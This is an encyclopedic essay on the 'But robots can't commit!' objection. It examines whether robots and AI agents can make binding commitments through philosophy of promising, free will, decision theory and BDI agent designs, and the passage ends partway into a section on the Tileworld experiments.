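# Can robots make commitments? The "But robots can't commit!" objection and the question of free will

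## What a commitment is and what the objection says

The "But robots can't commit!" objection is that a machine cannot make a promise, or any other commitment of the kind people make to each other, because it only does what its program makes it do. On this view, if the program makes the machine pursue whatever it has been programmed to value most, the machine will drop a commitment as soon as something better turns up. If the program instead makes it keep its commitments, it is only following the program. The philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice named the objection in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (2016). They were looking for ways to build robots that people would be willing to rely on, and this was the first difficulty they ran into.

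The argument applies equally to agents built on language models, because it does not depend on the machine having a body. These agents now send email and buy things for their users, so they have many occasions to tell people what they will do.

### Commitment in the strict sense

People use the word "commitment" for several things, which Michael distinguishes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022) using invented characters. Agnes has made a commitment to pick Sam up at the airport tomorrow, so she owes it to him to do so. Frank and Roger are committed to something without owing anybody anything. Frank could not choose between the cinema and the theatre, settled on the cinema, and is now committed to that plan. Roger is committed to birdwatching, which means he spends a lot of time and money on it and turns down other things for it.

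Agnes has what philosophers call a commitment in the strict sense. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) give the standard definition in *The Sense of Commitment*: a relation between an agent who commits, an agent who receives the commitment, and an action. The first agent is obligated to the second to perform the action because she gave an assurance that she would and the second agent acknowledged it. The exchange must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. In their example, Susie tells Jennifer that she is willing to fetch the kids from school, Jennifer acknowledges it, and Susie then owes it to Jennifer to go. Promising is the standard case, but nobody has to say "I promise". A plain "yes" is enough when it is obvious that the speaker is accepting an obligation. A commitment of this kind is all or nothing, because the assurance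 and acknowledgement either took place or did not.

People owe everyone a duty not to harm them, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out, they owe the keeping of a promise only to the person they promised, and they choose whether to take on that duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over the matter, so Sam decides whether Agnes must still come. Philosophers have long puzzled over how someone can create a duty just by speaking, which David Hume compared to transubstantiation. They still disagree, but one can accept the definition without settling that dispute.

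Frank's plan also has a kind of authority over him, though a weaker one. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention settles a question so that the agent can move on to the next. If Frank starts weighing the theatre against the cinema again when he has to pick a metro line, his decision has achieved nothing and he is being irrational, but he wrongs nobody. If the line to the cinema is closed, he can drop the plan himself, whereas Agnes has to ask Sam. Roger's commitment has even less authority because it is just a disposition, and if his interest in birds fades over the winter, he has not even been irrational.

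A commitment is also easy to confuse with a prediction. Sam expects Agnes to turn up, and he may also expect rain. He is mistaken if either doesn't happen, but only Agnes's absence gives him grounds for complaint. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) uses the term "normative expectations" for expectations like Sam's of Agnes, where the partner is entitled to demand the action. The difference is easy to miss with machines because they can be so predictable, but a lift that has come every time for twenty years has not promised to come.

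Finally, the obligation does not depend on the promiser's state of mind. As *Making Sense of Self Talk* puts it, "Insincere commitments are as binding as sincere ones." Even if Agnes never meant to drive to the airport, she still owes Sam the lift. Conversely, people can feel committed, or expect others to be, when nobody has given an assurance. Michael and his co-authors call this the sense of commitment to distinguish it from strict commitment.

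### What commitments are for, and why anyone believes them

Commitments make behaviour predictable even when desires and interests change. They allow a taxi driver to take a stranger across town before being paid, and a construction worker to turn up every day for pay that arrives at the end of the month. People lift one end of a heavy table only if they have some confidence that someone else will lift the other. Game theorists study the same problem in the stag hunt. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, so each is tempted to catch a hare by himself instead. If each can commit to the stag, and the other believes it, both do better than they would by hunting hares.

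The belief is the hard part, and *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong* calls it the credibility problem for commitments. Suppose that on the way to the school Susie is invited to something she would much rather do, which was not an option when she made her promise to Jennifer. Why should she keep to her plan? If there is no good answer, Jennifer has no reason to rely on the promise in the first place, because she can foresee that better options may come up, and a promise that nobody relies on does not serve its purpose.

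Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in his whole crop. The farmer with the later crop reasons that once he has helped, his neighbour will have nothing more to gain by helping him in return. He therefore stays at home, and both lose corn. The problem arises here between two humans, neither of whom has made an error in reasoning.

One family of solutions changes people's incentives. Thomas Hobbes thought that words alone were too weak to restrain people's ambition and greed unless they feared a power that could punish them. A contract with a penalty clause applies his remedy on a small scale. The economist Thomas Schelling studied more drastic solutions. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can tear out the steering wheel and wave it from the window. Schelling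 also saw that contracts cannot secure every promise. A kidnapper might be willing to release a hostage who promises not to testify, but no court will enforce that promise, so the hostage has to give him some other assurance, such as evidence of a crime that the hostage has committed. These devices work, but it is odd to describe them as resisting temptation, because a driver without a steering wheel can no longer act on the urge to swerve.

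People also keep promises without any such arrangement. Two friends who agree to go for a walk do not sign anything. Michael and colleagues rightly point out that saying the friends go because they are obligated to still leaves unexplained what makes people do what they are obligated to do. Michael and Salice list some possible motives, including the wish to keep a good reputation and the prospect of feeling guilty. So the credibility problem arises for any agent whose interests can change. A robot seems special because its program determines what it will do when something better turns up.

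### The objection step by step

Michael and Salice do not endorse the objection. They put it forward as something many people might feel, and they offer a guess at the intuition behind it: that robots are "not free to value action options simply because they have made a commitment". They then ask how a robot could ever resist the option that its program makes it value most, and add that if the program simply favours whatever the robot has committed to, one may doubt that the robot acts because of the commitment. Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

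1. An agent can make a commitment only if it can keep to the promised act when a more attractive option turns up.
2. An agent can make a commitment only if it can do the promised act because of the commitment.
3. A robot always takes the option that its program makes it value most.
4. The program either gives commitments no special weight or puts the promised act first.
5. If it gives them no special weight, the robot abandons the promised act whenever it values something else more, and so fails the demand in premise 1. (This is the first horn of the objection.)
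6. If it puts the promised act first, the robot does the act because of its program and not because of the commitment, and so fails the demand in premise 2. (This is the second horn.)
7. So a robot cannot make a commitment.

Rackham, a real robot guide that Michael and Salice describe, made explicit agreements with museum visitors to take them round an exhibition, checked that they were following, and waited for them when they fell behind. The first horn of the dilemma can be illustrated by an imaginary version of Rackham whose program scores each option by the number of people it would be guiding. When a school class comes in halfway through a tour for two, this robot leaves the couple to guide the class. To illustrate the second horn, suppose the engineers add an instruction to finish every tour the robot has agreed to. The robot now stays with the couple, and the critic answers that it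 stays because of the instruction.

Premise 4 seems to leave out a case, because a program could give commitments some weight without putting them first. Rackham would then leave the couple for a class of thirty but not for a family of four. This doesn't help the robot much, because the critic can apply the first horn when the temptation outweighs the commitment and the second horn when it doesn't.

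Premises 1 and 2 are more doubtful. The strict definition mentions an assurance, an acknowledgement, common knowledge and an obligation, but not temptation or motives. People who give in to temptation have broken a commitment, so they must have had one. Somebody who picks up the kids only to avoid a row has still done what she was obligated to do. The critic must therefore be claiming that only an agent *able* to resist temptation, and *able* to act because of its commitment, can come under the obligation at all. This may well be true, but it is a further claim about what it takes to have obligations, and it needs an argument that Michael and Salice do not supply.

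The two horns also raise different problems. A robot on the first horn is unreliable and has the credibility problem in its worst form. On the second horn, the robot will finish the tour and everybody can know that it will, which makes it more credible than most people. It therefore has the credibility that makes commitments useful, even if it lacks something else.

Michael and Salice first wrote about robot commitment in *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014), a chapter from a conference at Aarhus, which discusses robots that engage in commitments and are motivated to honour them. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (2017), which contains the objection, aims more modestly for robots that exhibit or elicit a sense of commitment. It went online in September 2016 and appeared in the November 2017 issue of the International Journal of Social Robotics. Where it names the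 objection, it cites a page of John Searle's *Making the Social World* (2010). In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle writes that a promise gives people a reason to act whether or not they want to. He also finds a "gap" between the reasons for a decision and the making of it, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Freedom and Neurobiology*.

Salice and Michael returned to the subject in *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), which discusses five problems for roboticists who want to implement commitments. Hakli and Seibt, who edited the volume it appeared in, summarise the chapter's position in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017): full-blown commitments between people and robots might be impossible, but it may be enough if people tend to act as if the commitments were real. Hakli has since argued for the sceptical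 side. In his abstract for ISOS's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), he denies that robots are autonomous in the sense required for responsibility, and concludes that they are arguably not proper subjects of social commitments. His argument does not mention temptation or motives, so a good reply to both horns would not answer it.

### Free will, and what "programmed" means

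Michael and Salice recognise that the objection raises the larger questions of whether making commitments requires free will and whether even humans have it. They leave both questions open and turn to the practical question of how people treat robots. At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that they have not addressed whether a person would be right to think that a robot can honour a commitment.

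Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilism is the view that an agent can have free will even if determinism is true. In one old version, associated with Hobbes, people are free when they do what they want and nothing obstructs them. Libertarianism, which here is unrelated to politics, is the view that free will requires choices that the past does not determine, and that people make such choices. Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will, "deserve" here means deserving praise or blame simply for having done the act, not because blaming people has good effects.

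The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons why determinism seems to threaten free will. If only one future is possible, nobody could ever have done otherwise. And if the causes of an act were in place before the agent was born, the agent is not its ultimate source. The two horns raise similar worries about robots. On the first, a robot could not have done anything but take its top-ranked option, and on the second, it does the right thing, but the source of the act seems to be whoever wrote the program. Both worries also arise for people if determinism is true, and a free-will sceptic who thinks that commitments require free will has to conclude that people do not make them either. This is presumably why Michael and Salice put their question about humans next to the one about robots.

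Still, being programmed differs from being determined, since people in a deterministic world would have causes but no programmer. The objection gets much of its intuitive force from the programmer, and how much depends on the machine. In a system with written rules, one can point to the line where somebody ranked the options or told the system to finish every tour. A trained system learns its behaviour from data and feedback. Fortune (2015) already described machine-learning programs that develop their own internal representations from training examples. Engineers write the learning procedure and choose the examples and feedback, but nobody writes down how the finished system should rank a promise against a better offer. There may therefore be no line to point to when it keeps or breaks its word.

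Premise 3 is therefore not obviously true of a trained system. Such a system may have no single ranking of options that it always follows, and if it has one, people can only infer it from what the system does. The critic can make the weaker claim that a trained system does whatever its training has disposed it to do. That is more plausible, but it does less to distinguish machines from people, whose upbringing also strongly affects whether they keep their promises. Many actual agents combine a trained model with written instructions and fixed limits added by developers, so the same agent might keep one promise because of a rule somebody wrote and another because of its training.

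## Can any agent resist the option it values most?

The first horn of the objection relies on Michael and Salice's question of how a robot could ever resist the option that its program makes it value most. The answer depends on what "values most" means. If it means whatever the agent ends up choosing, neither robots nor humans can resist it, but both can resist it if it means whatever some part of the agent scores highest at that moment.

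### Two meanings of "values most"

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. When Agnes drives to the airport although she could have stayed in bed, they say that she has revealed a preference for driving, and they give the drive a higher number, called its utility. Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools* that on these definitions "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency." Egoists, altruists and political militants all maximise their own utility by these definitions, provided that their choices are consistent. If Agnes had stayed in bed, economists would have concluded that she valued staying in bed more. She cannot resist the option she values most in this sense, because whichever option she chooses counts as the one she values most.

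If the more attractive option is by definition the one the agent takes, then nobody has ever kept a promise when a more attractive option was available. A critic who relies on this meaning must therefore conclude, from the objection's own first premise, that humans cannot commit either.

Sen does allow that the theory rules out inconsistent choices. But if somebody takes x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday, it is hard in practice to tell whether she was inconsistent or her preferences changed, because people like variety and their tastes change over time. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who think the theory unfalsifiable, some who think it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who think it patently false.

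On the second meaning, an agent values options before choosing, and this valuing may or may not settle the choice. The philosopher Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, takes preferences to be an agent's comparative evaluations of the options. An agent's choices often reflect these evaluations, but a choice may instead come from habit or from carrying out an earlier plan without reconsidering it. Some machines also have a component that scores options, and whether such a machine can act against its highest score depends on how engineers designed it to use the scores.

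Human self-control is also puzzling on this second meaning. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, decision theory suggests that people will always give in to temptation, which makes it hard to explain how they ever resist it. Michael and Salice raise the same problem for robots that decision theorists had already raised for humans.

### A robot with a better offer

Imagine a hospital robot that has promised a nurse it will bring clean linen to her ward at noon. It scores tasks by how useful they are to the hospital, and it gives the linen delivery a 6. Shortly before noon, an administrator asks it to move some office furniture, which it scores at 9. It cannot move the furniture and still deliver the linen on time.

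If the robot is a plain maximiser, it takes the task with the highest score and leaves the nurse without linen. If its program instead subtracts 5 from any option that would break a promise, the administrator's furniture job scores 4 and the robot brings the linen. But if that job is worth 12, it still scores 7 after the penalty, and the robot leaves. A third program removes every option that would break a promise and then picks the best of the rest, so the robot brings the linen in both cases.

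| Program | Furniture scored at 9 | Furniture scored at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | Leaves (9 against 6) | Leaves (12 against 6) |
| Penalty of 5 for breaking a promise | Stays (4 against 6) | Leaves (7 against 6) |
| Filter on promise-breaking options | Stays | Stays |

The plain maximiser is the robot that the first horn describes, and it resists nothing. The penalty robot is harder to classify. It turns down a task that scores 9 for one that scores 6, which looks like resistance, but the penalty reduces the 9 to 4, so the robot is still choosing the higher total. Human cases can be just as ambiguous. If Susie fetches the kids because she would feel guilty at the party, most people would say that she resisted the temptation to go, though one could also say that guilt had spoiled the party for her. Under either description, this robot will keep its promise when the other task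 scores below 11 and break it when the other task scores above 11. Engineers can raise that threshold by increasing the penalty, and if no task can score more than 100, a penalty of 95 will make the robot keep its promise whatever the other task is.

The filter robot is the most plausible case of resisting. Its scoring rule still gives the furniture 12, twice the linen's score, but it brings the linen anyway. The higher score can also affect what the robot does, because if the nurse releases it from the promise, the furniture goes back on the list and the robot leaves at once. Engineers could also have it ask her for a release when it has to turn down something much better, which would be pointless in a robot that valued the linen most.

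One might object that this robot has no urge to overcome, because it never compares the furniture with the linen. That makes it look like Schelling's driver, who has thrown away his steering wheel. But the driver cannot swerve even if everybody agrees that he should, whereas the robot will go as soon as the nurse lets it. People who receive promises also seldom ask the promiser to struggle. A friend who would never consider skipping the airport run for a party is easier to rely on than one who agonises over it, and her promise counts just as much.

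A more technical reply is that the filter robot is a maximiser after all. If we lower the score of every promise-breaking option below the lowest score that any other option can get, the robot always picks the option with the highest score. This is correct, but we can also write down a function for Agnes that ranks driving to the airport first. The reply therefore goes back to the meaning of "values most" on which nobody can resist the option they value most.

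Making the function fit also takes some work. The robot picks furniture over linen when it has promised nothing, but today it has made a promise and picks linen. By Sen's account of the theory, the robot is either inconsistent or has changed its preferences, unless the theorist counts bringing linen after a promise and bringing linen without one as different options. A theorist who may divide options that finely can fit a function to almost any behaviour, so we learn little about the robot from the fit. Engineers who open the robot up will find two scores, 12 and 6, and a filter. If they delete the filter, the robot will leave, even though its scores haven't changed.

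None of this settles whether the filter robot stays *because of* the promise, which is the second horn's question.

### Choosing against one's preference

Sen wanted economics to account for what he called commitment, which he contrasted with sympathy. If the thought of other people being tortured makes someone ill, he has a personal interest in stopping it, and he acts from sympathy. If the thought leaves him no worse off, but he believes torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, he acts from commitment. He may then knowingly choose an act that is worse for him than another available one. The filter robot is closer to commitment, while the penalty robot is closer to sympathy because breaking its promise would lower its own total.

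Economists can reply that Sen uses "preference" too narrowly. If a person's preferences are her ranking of the options with everything taken into account, including her views about torture, then someone who helps to stop torture prefers to help, and no choice counts as going against preference. They may be right about the word, but the two robots still work differently. Sen thought a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, only one of which is the chooser's welfare, and an overall ranking doesn't show what went into the compromise.

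Sen's contrast depends on the agent's own welfare, which the hospital robot may not have, since its scores measure usefulness to the hospital. This might seem to be another reason to exclude machines, but the later version of the idea does not depend on welfare. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) argues that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. The filter robot has a goal, at least in the thin sense engineers use, and a rule that overrides it.

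### Is it rational to stay?

An agent that can turn down a higher score might still be foolish to do so. Andreou describes this worry as a dilemma, because it seems redundant to commit to an option the agent already prefers and irrational to commit to one it does not. She answers that agents who cannot commit to an option they do not prefer miss out on some of the benefits of cooperation and self-control.

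Her main illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two bank robbers each face two years in prison for illegal possession of a gun, and another ten if there is enough evidence of the robbery. The district attorney offers each a year off for giving evidence against the other. If his partner talks, a robber who also talks serves eleven years instead of twelve. If his partner keeps quiet, he serves one year instead of two by talking. Talking saves him a year either way, so both robbers talk and serve eleven years, when they could have served two by keeping quiet.

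The robbers are selfish, but their dilemma does not depend on selfishness. Andreou borrows an example from Peter Vanderschraaf in which shipwrecked angels have one biscuit between them. Each wants the others to have it, so nobody eats and they all starve. Giving robots unselfish goals would therefore not keep them out of such dilemmas.

The hospital robot faces a similar problem if the nurse can offer it something in return. Suppose she can do it a favour in the morning, worth 4 points, but will do so only if she believes it will bring the linen. Both know the furniture job, worth 9 points, is coming. If the robot is a plain maximiser and she can tell, it gets no favour and ends the day with 9 points. The filter robot gets the favour and brings the linen, for a total of 10 points. It does better by the maximiser's own scoring, even though it chooses the lower-scoring task at noon.

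David Gauthier built a theory of morality on results like this. As Darwall explains in *Rational Agent* (2022), Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximises her own utility everywhere else. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational for an agent to acquire this disposition, because it benefits her in dealings with others who have it. Second, once she has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

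McClennen (2009) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier claims this only under certain conditions. One is that other people have some ability to tell who will cooperate. In the hospital example, a maximiser that gets away with a false promise collects the favour and moves the furniture, for 13 points. If the nurse spots false promises with probability *p*, and then withholds the favour, the maximiser averages 9*p* + 13(1 − *p*), or 13 − 4*p*. This is less than the filter robot's 10 only if *p* is above three quarters. If the furniture is worth 12, the filter robot does worse however perceptive the nurse is, because a maximiser that she always catches still gets 12.

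The second step of Gauthier's argument is the weaker one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines a man who escapes an armed robber's threats by taking a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, the robot may benefit from having a filter, but bringing the linen at noon may still be a mistake, since it has already had the favour. This is a serious objection to Gauthier, but it does not help the critic of robots, because the first horn is about whether a robot *can* keep to the promised act. Robots may even meet Gauthier's requirements more easily than humans, because engineers can install the disposition. People have to acquire it, and it is not obvious that they can do so just by noticing that it would benefit them.

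### Intending to do what one will have no reason to do

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money will be in the person's bank account by ten the next morning. The person is then free not to drink.

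By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to that. She will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If she can see this at midnight, she will expect not to drink it, so she does not intend to. She also can't form the intention now while planning to change her mind later, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes the agent as seeming to have an excellent reason to intend the act and no reason to do it.

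The nurse's favour is like the billionaire's money, since the robot has it before the time comes to act. If the robot had no reason to bring the linen other than the favour, and it reasoned like Kavka's agent, it could not sincerely intend to bring it. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) examines the response that a person can intend to drink the toxin if it is rational for her to drink it. A follower of Gauthier could say that it is rational, because intending to drink and then drinking makes her a millionaire, which is well worth a day of illness. The weakest point of Kavka's argument is his assumption that only what is still to come can give her a reason to drink, because that is exactly what his opponents deny.

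Promises work better in Kavka's toxin puzzle than bare intentions. Kavka rules out tricks that would make the money easy to win, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to punish failure. He also rules out promising another person to drink the toxin, if that person would not later release the agent from the promise. He therefore assumes that an ordinary promise to another person can supply the missing reason to drink. The robot has made such a promise to the nurse, who is still waiting for her linen at noon.

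A robot might also have less trouble with the billionaire's offer than a human would. If it could write a locked instruction into its own program at midnight, it could do for itself what a person needs the hypnotist to do. It would then have to drink the toxin, or its robot equivalent. Kavka holds that intentions rest on reasons, so a critic may say that a locked instruction is not an intention. But that objection concerns why the robot acts and doesn't show that it is unable to hold out.

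### Resolute choice

Kavka's agent goes wrong one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes many people who do the same, making a series of choices that each seem well suited to their concerns but together serve them badly. Edward McClennen's remedy is "resolute choice", which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even if one would choose differently when looking only at what lies ahead. The usual illustration is Ulysses and the Sirens. A naive sailor plans to sail past them and ends up on the rocks. A sophisticated sailor foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute sailor decides to sail past and does so without being tied.

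A sophisticated agent can do worse than a resolute one. If the hospital robot foresees that it will leave for the furniture, it could let the nurse lock it onto the linen route in exchange for the favour. If fitting the lock uses up half a point, the robot ends the day with 9.5, while a resolute robot gets the full 10. Andreou suggests that such devices may be needlessly roundabout if rational agents can be resolute. They may also be hard to find or arrange, and a procrastinator may put off arranging them too.

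But why should a past plan matter to an agent that would now rather do something else? One possible answer is that adopting the plan changes what the agent prefers. Then the robot no longer prefers the furniture at noon, so it has nothing to resist. Another is that the preference stays and the agent acts against it, which many decision theorists would call irrational. McClennen's defenders have to choose between these two unwelcome answers. For the first horn, though, it is enough that an agent can act against its preference, and the filter robot shows that this is possible. The agent needs a record of its plan and some way for the record to limit its choices, and machines can have both.

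Andreou suggests that the conflict arises because people tend to judge a plan as a whole but an action at the moment it happens, so a good plan can seem to contain a bad step. If they judged both in the same way, she argues, the verdicts would agree. Promising and bringing the linen, judged as a whole, earns 10 points, which beats 9 for doing without the promise. Judged at noon, leaving is worth 9 and staying 6, and a habit of sticking to plans looks as bad as the single act of staying. This explains the conflict well, but it does not settle which way of judging the robot should use, and at noon the robot could still ask why it should care about a whole that is mostly over.

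The phrase "the option it values most" is also a problem, because it assumes that there is one. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that causes pain. He receives $10,000 each time he turns it up one setting, and he can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go one higher. But at the top he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. His preferences run in a circle, so there is no setting he values most.

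Budolfson (2024) says in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, an article on Andreou's *Choosing Well*, that some critics of standard choice theory use cases like this to argue that circular preferences can be rational. If they are right, even a rational agent sometimes has to stop at one setting while preferring the next. A robot that compared its options two at a time could have the same problem, and would then need some ability to resist its preferences just to look after itself.

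### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's theory of intention gives a more everyday reason for staying, which is that people do not have time to weigh everything afresh. Once Frank has settled on the cinema, he does not normally consider options that conflict with his plan. The filter robot does roughly the same, and engineers have built working agents like this. Bratman adds that people who have announced an intention have a further reason to stick to it, because they want others to see them as reliable. Michael points out that this can happen without an announcement. Roger may find it harder to give up birdwatching simply because people have seen him carrying expensive equipment.

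Richard Holton applies a similar idea to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He uses "resolution" for an intention that people form to resist desires they expect to have later. Temptation often affects people's judgement as well as their desires, so that a second drink seems sensible by the time someone offers it. They would do better not to reconsider their resolution at that point, because they are likely to decide wrongly.

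Holton's account protects only people who do not reconsider. If someone has reconsidered and now sincerely judges that the second drink is best, the account gives them no reason to refuse it. It should be easy for a robot to leave a question closed. The robot may not feel anything like the effort that Holton associates with willpower, but people value that effort mainly because it helps them resist temptation. A robot that can resist without it lacks nothing that a promise requires.

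Still, both theories suit self-control better than they suit promising. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break and, when it ends, prefers to watch another. Her preference has shifted temporarily, and she seems to do better by her own standards if she does not give in. Bratman holds that the regret she can expect to feel if she gives in is a reason to stick to her plan. He also uses expected regret to explain why nobody should drink Kavka's toxin, since nobody would regret leaving it alone.

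An agent tempted to break a promise often has no later regret to expect. Susie might never regret going to the party, and the hospital robot would score the furniture at 12 before noon, at noon and a week later. Expected regret therefore gives neither of them a reason to stay. If they have a reason, it is that Jennifer and the nurse have a claim on them, which a theory of how individuals stick to their own plans does not explain. But the theory does describe a way to resist a better offer, which is the only ability that robots lack according to the first horn.

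Michael observes that Bratman also gives no principle for deciding when to persist with an intention, and that it would be silly to stick to one blindly in the face of important new information. The filter robot as described would keep delivering linen during a fire. Engineers could tell it to drop its promises for anything that scores above 500, but it would then behave exactly like a penalty robot with a penalty of 494, and could still break a promise for a valuable enough piece of office furniture. They would do better to list the kinds of reason that excuse a broken promise, such as danger to somebody's life. People treat promises in much the same way. Sam will forgive Agnes for missing the airport run if she had to take a neighbour to hospital, but not if she went to a party, however good it was.

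## How machines are built to hold to a commitment

The filter that keeps the hospital robot on its linen delivery is a simplified version of a design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. While a robot works out what would be best, the world may change and make its answer useless. To deal with this problem, they let a robot's existing plans limit what it thinks about.

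### The filter and its override

A robot built this way usually has gaps in its plans. If it has decided to get a certain book, one component proposes ways of doing so, such as going to the library or to a bookshop. Another component monitors the surroundings and proposes options unrelated to its existing plans. Every proposal then goes through a "compatibility filter", which checks whether it conflicts with something the robot already intends to do. The robot normally discards proposals that conflict, then weighs the rest and adopts the best one as a new intention.

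The check has to take much less computation than weighing the options, or it would save nothing. One suggestion is to compare only times and places, so that an option fails if it overlaps with an intended action. A rough test like this makes mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets some conflicting options through and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones.

A robot that never reconsidered its plans would handle unexpected events badly, so the design also has an override, a set of conditions that the robot checks alongside the filter. If an option fails the filter but meets one of these conditions, the robot weighs it against the plan it conflicts with, and may decide to keep the plan. An agent is "cautious" when it reconsiders a plan in this way and "bold" when it carries on without reconsidering.

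Neither is always right. The paper's example is Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, repair is slightly better but the thinking cost more than it gained |
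| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it after all | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube of a worse kind | Ignores it | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | Ignores it | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would crowd out important work | Ignores it | Yes |

Designers can adjust the override so that a robot less often reconsiders its plan for nothing, but it will then more often miss a worthwhile change, and vice versa. They cannot avoid both mistakes, because a robot that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would in effect have the answer beforehand and could switch without deliberating.

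Like the hospital robot, Rosie can pass over a better option, but Rosie does so only to save time. If its processor could compare tubes instantly, it would have no reason to ignore the spare. A promise is different, because the nurse's claim to her linen would be just as strong if the hospital robot had a faster processor. The override is also a problem, because once it reopens a plan, the robot weighs the options by its beliefs and desires, and a promise that only the filter was protecting is no longer protected. Engineers who want the robot to keep promises therefore have to make promises count in that weighing as well.

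### Goals that persist

How long should an agent hold on to a goal? Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, treated this as a question for logic, and set out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not give up the goal before it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. In symbols:

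P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[ BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, never *p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ]

The last part means that *x* must hold one of the two beliefs before it can drop the goal. Let *x* be the hospital robot and *p* the statement that the linen is on the ward. The formula doesn't mention the furniture, so a robot that satisfies the formula cannot give up on the linen merely because the furniture is worth more. The definition specifies what the robot has to do, but engineers still have to build a robot that does it.

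Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker kind of commitment, in which the agent may drop the goal if it believes some further condition no longer holds. For the hospital robot, that condition might be that the nurse still wants the linen.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned the question of when to let go into a choice between strategies. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, which the system represents separately.) They describe three:

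| Strategy | The robot keeps its intention to deliver the linen until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that the linen has arrived |
| Single-minded | it believes that the linen has arrived, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | it believes that the linen has arrived, or no longer has the delivery as a goal |

Written out, the single-minded strategy is the rule

INTEND(A◇φ) → A[ INTEND(A◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ) ) ]

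where φ is the linen's having arrived, A means "in every possible future", E "in at least one", ◇ "at some point" and U "until". The blind strategy leaves out everything after BEL(φ). The open-minded strategy replaces the final BEL with GOAL.

Suppose the laundry burns down with all the linen in it. The single-minded robot gives up the delivery, as it should. The blind robot carries on. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only what it believes possible, so a robot that cannot drop the intention also cannot conclude that the delivery has become impossible. The open-minded robot gives up too, but it would also give up if moving furniture replaced the delivery among its goals, which is the behaviour criticised in the first horn of the dilemma. Single-minded commitment is therefore the closest of the three to keeping a promise.

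The rule doesn't guarantee that a robot will do what it committed to, because it depends on what the robot believes. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* that it has succeeded, given a further axiom that no agent holds an intention for ever. The agent will therefore actually succeed only if its beliefs are true. They admit that the theorem is less useful than one would like, since the proof holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. If a robot's faulty sensor registers the linen as delivered when the nurse hasn't received it, the robot has still satisfied all three strategies.

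### Does persistence pay?

The main experiments on this question used Tileworld. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes it as a simulated robot in a changing and unpredictable simulated environment. The robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish when the robot is halfway there, or a better one may open nearby.

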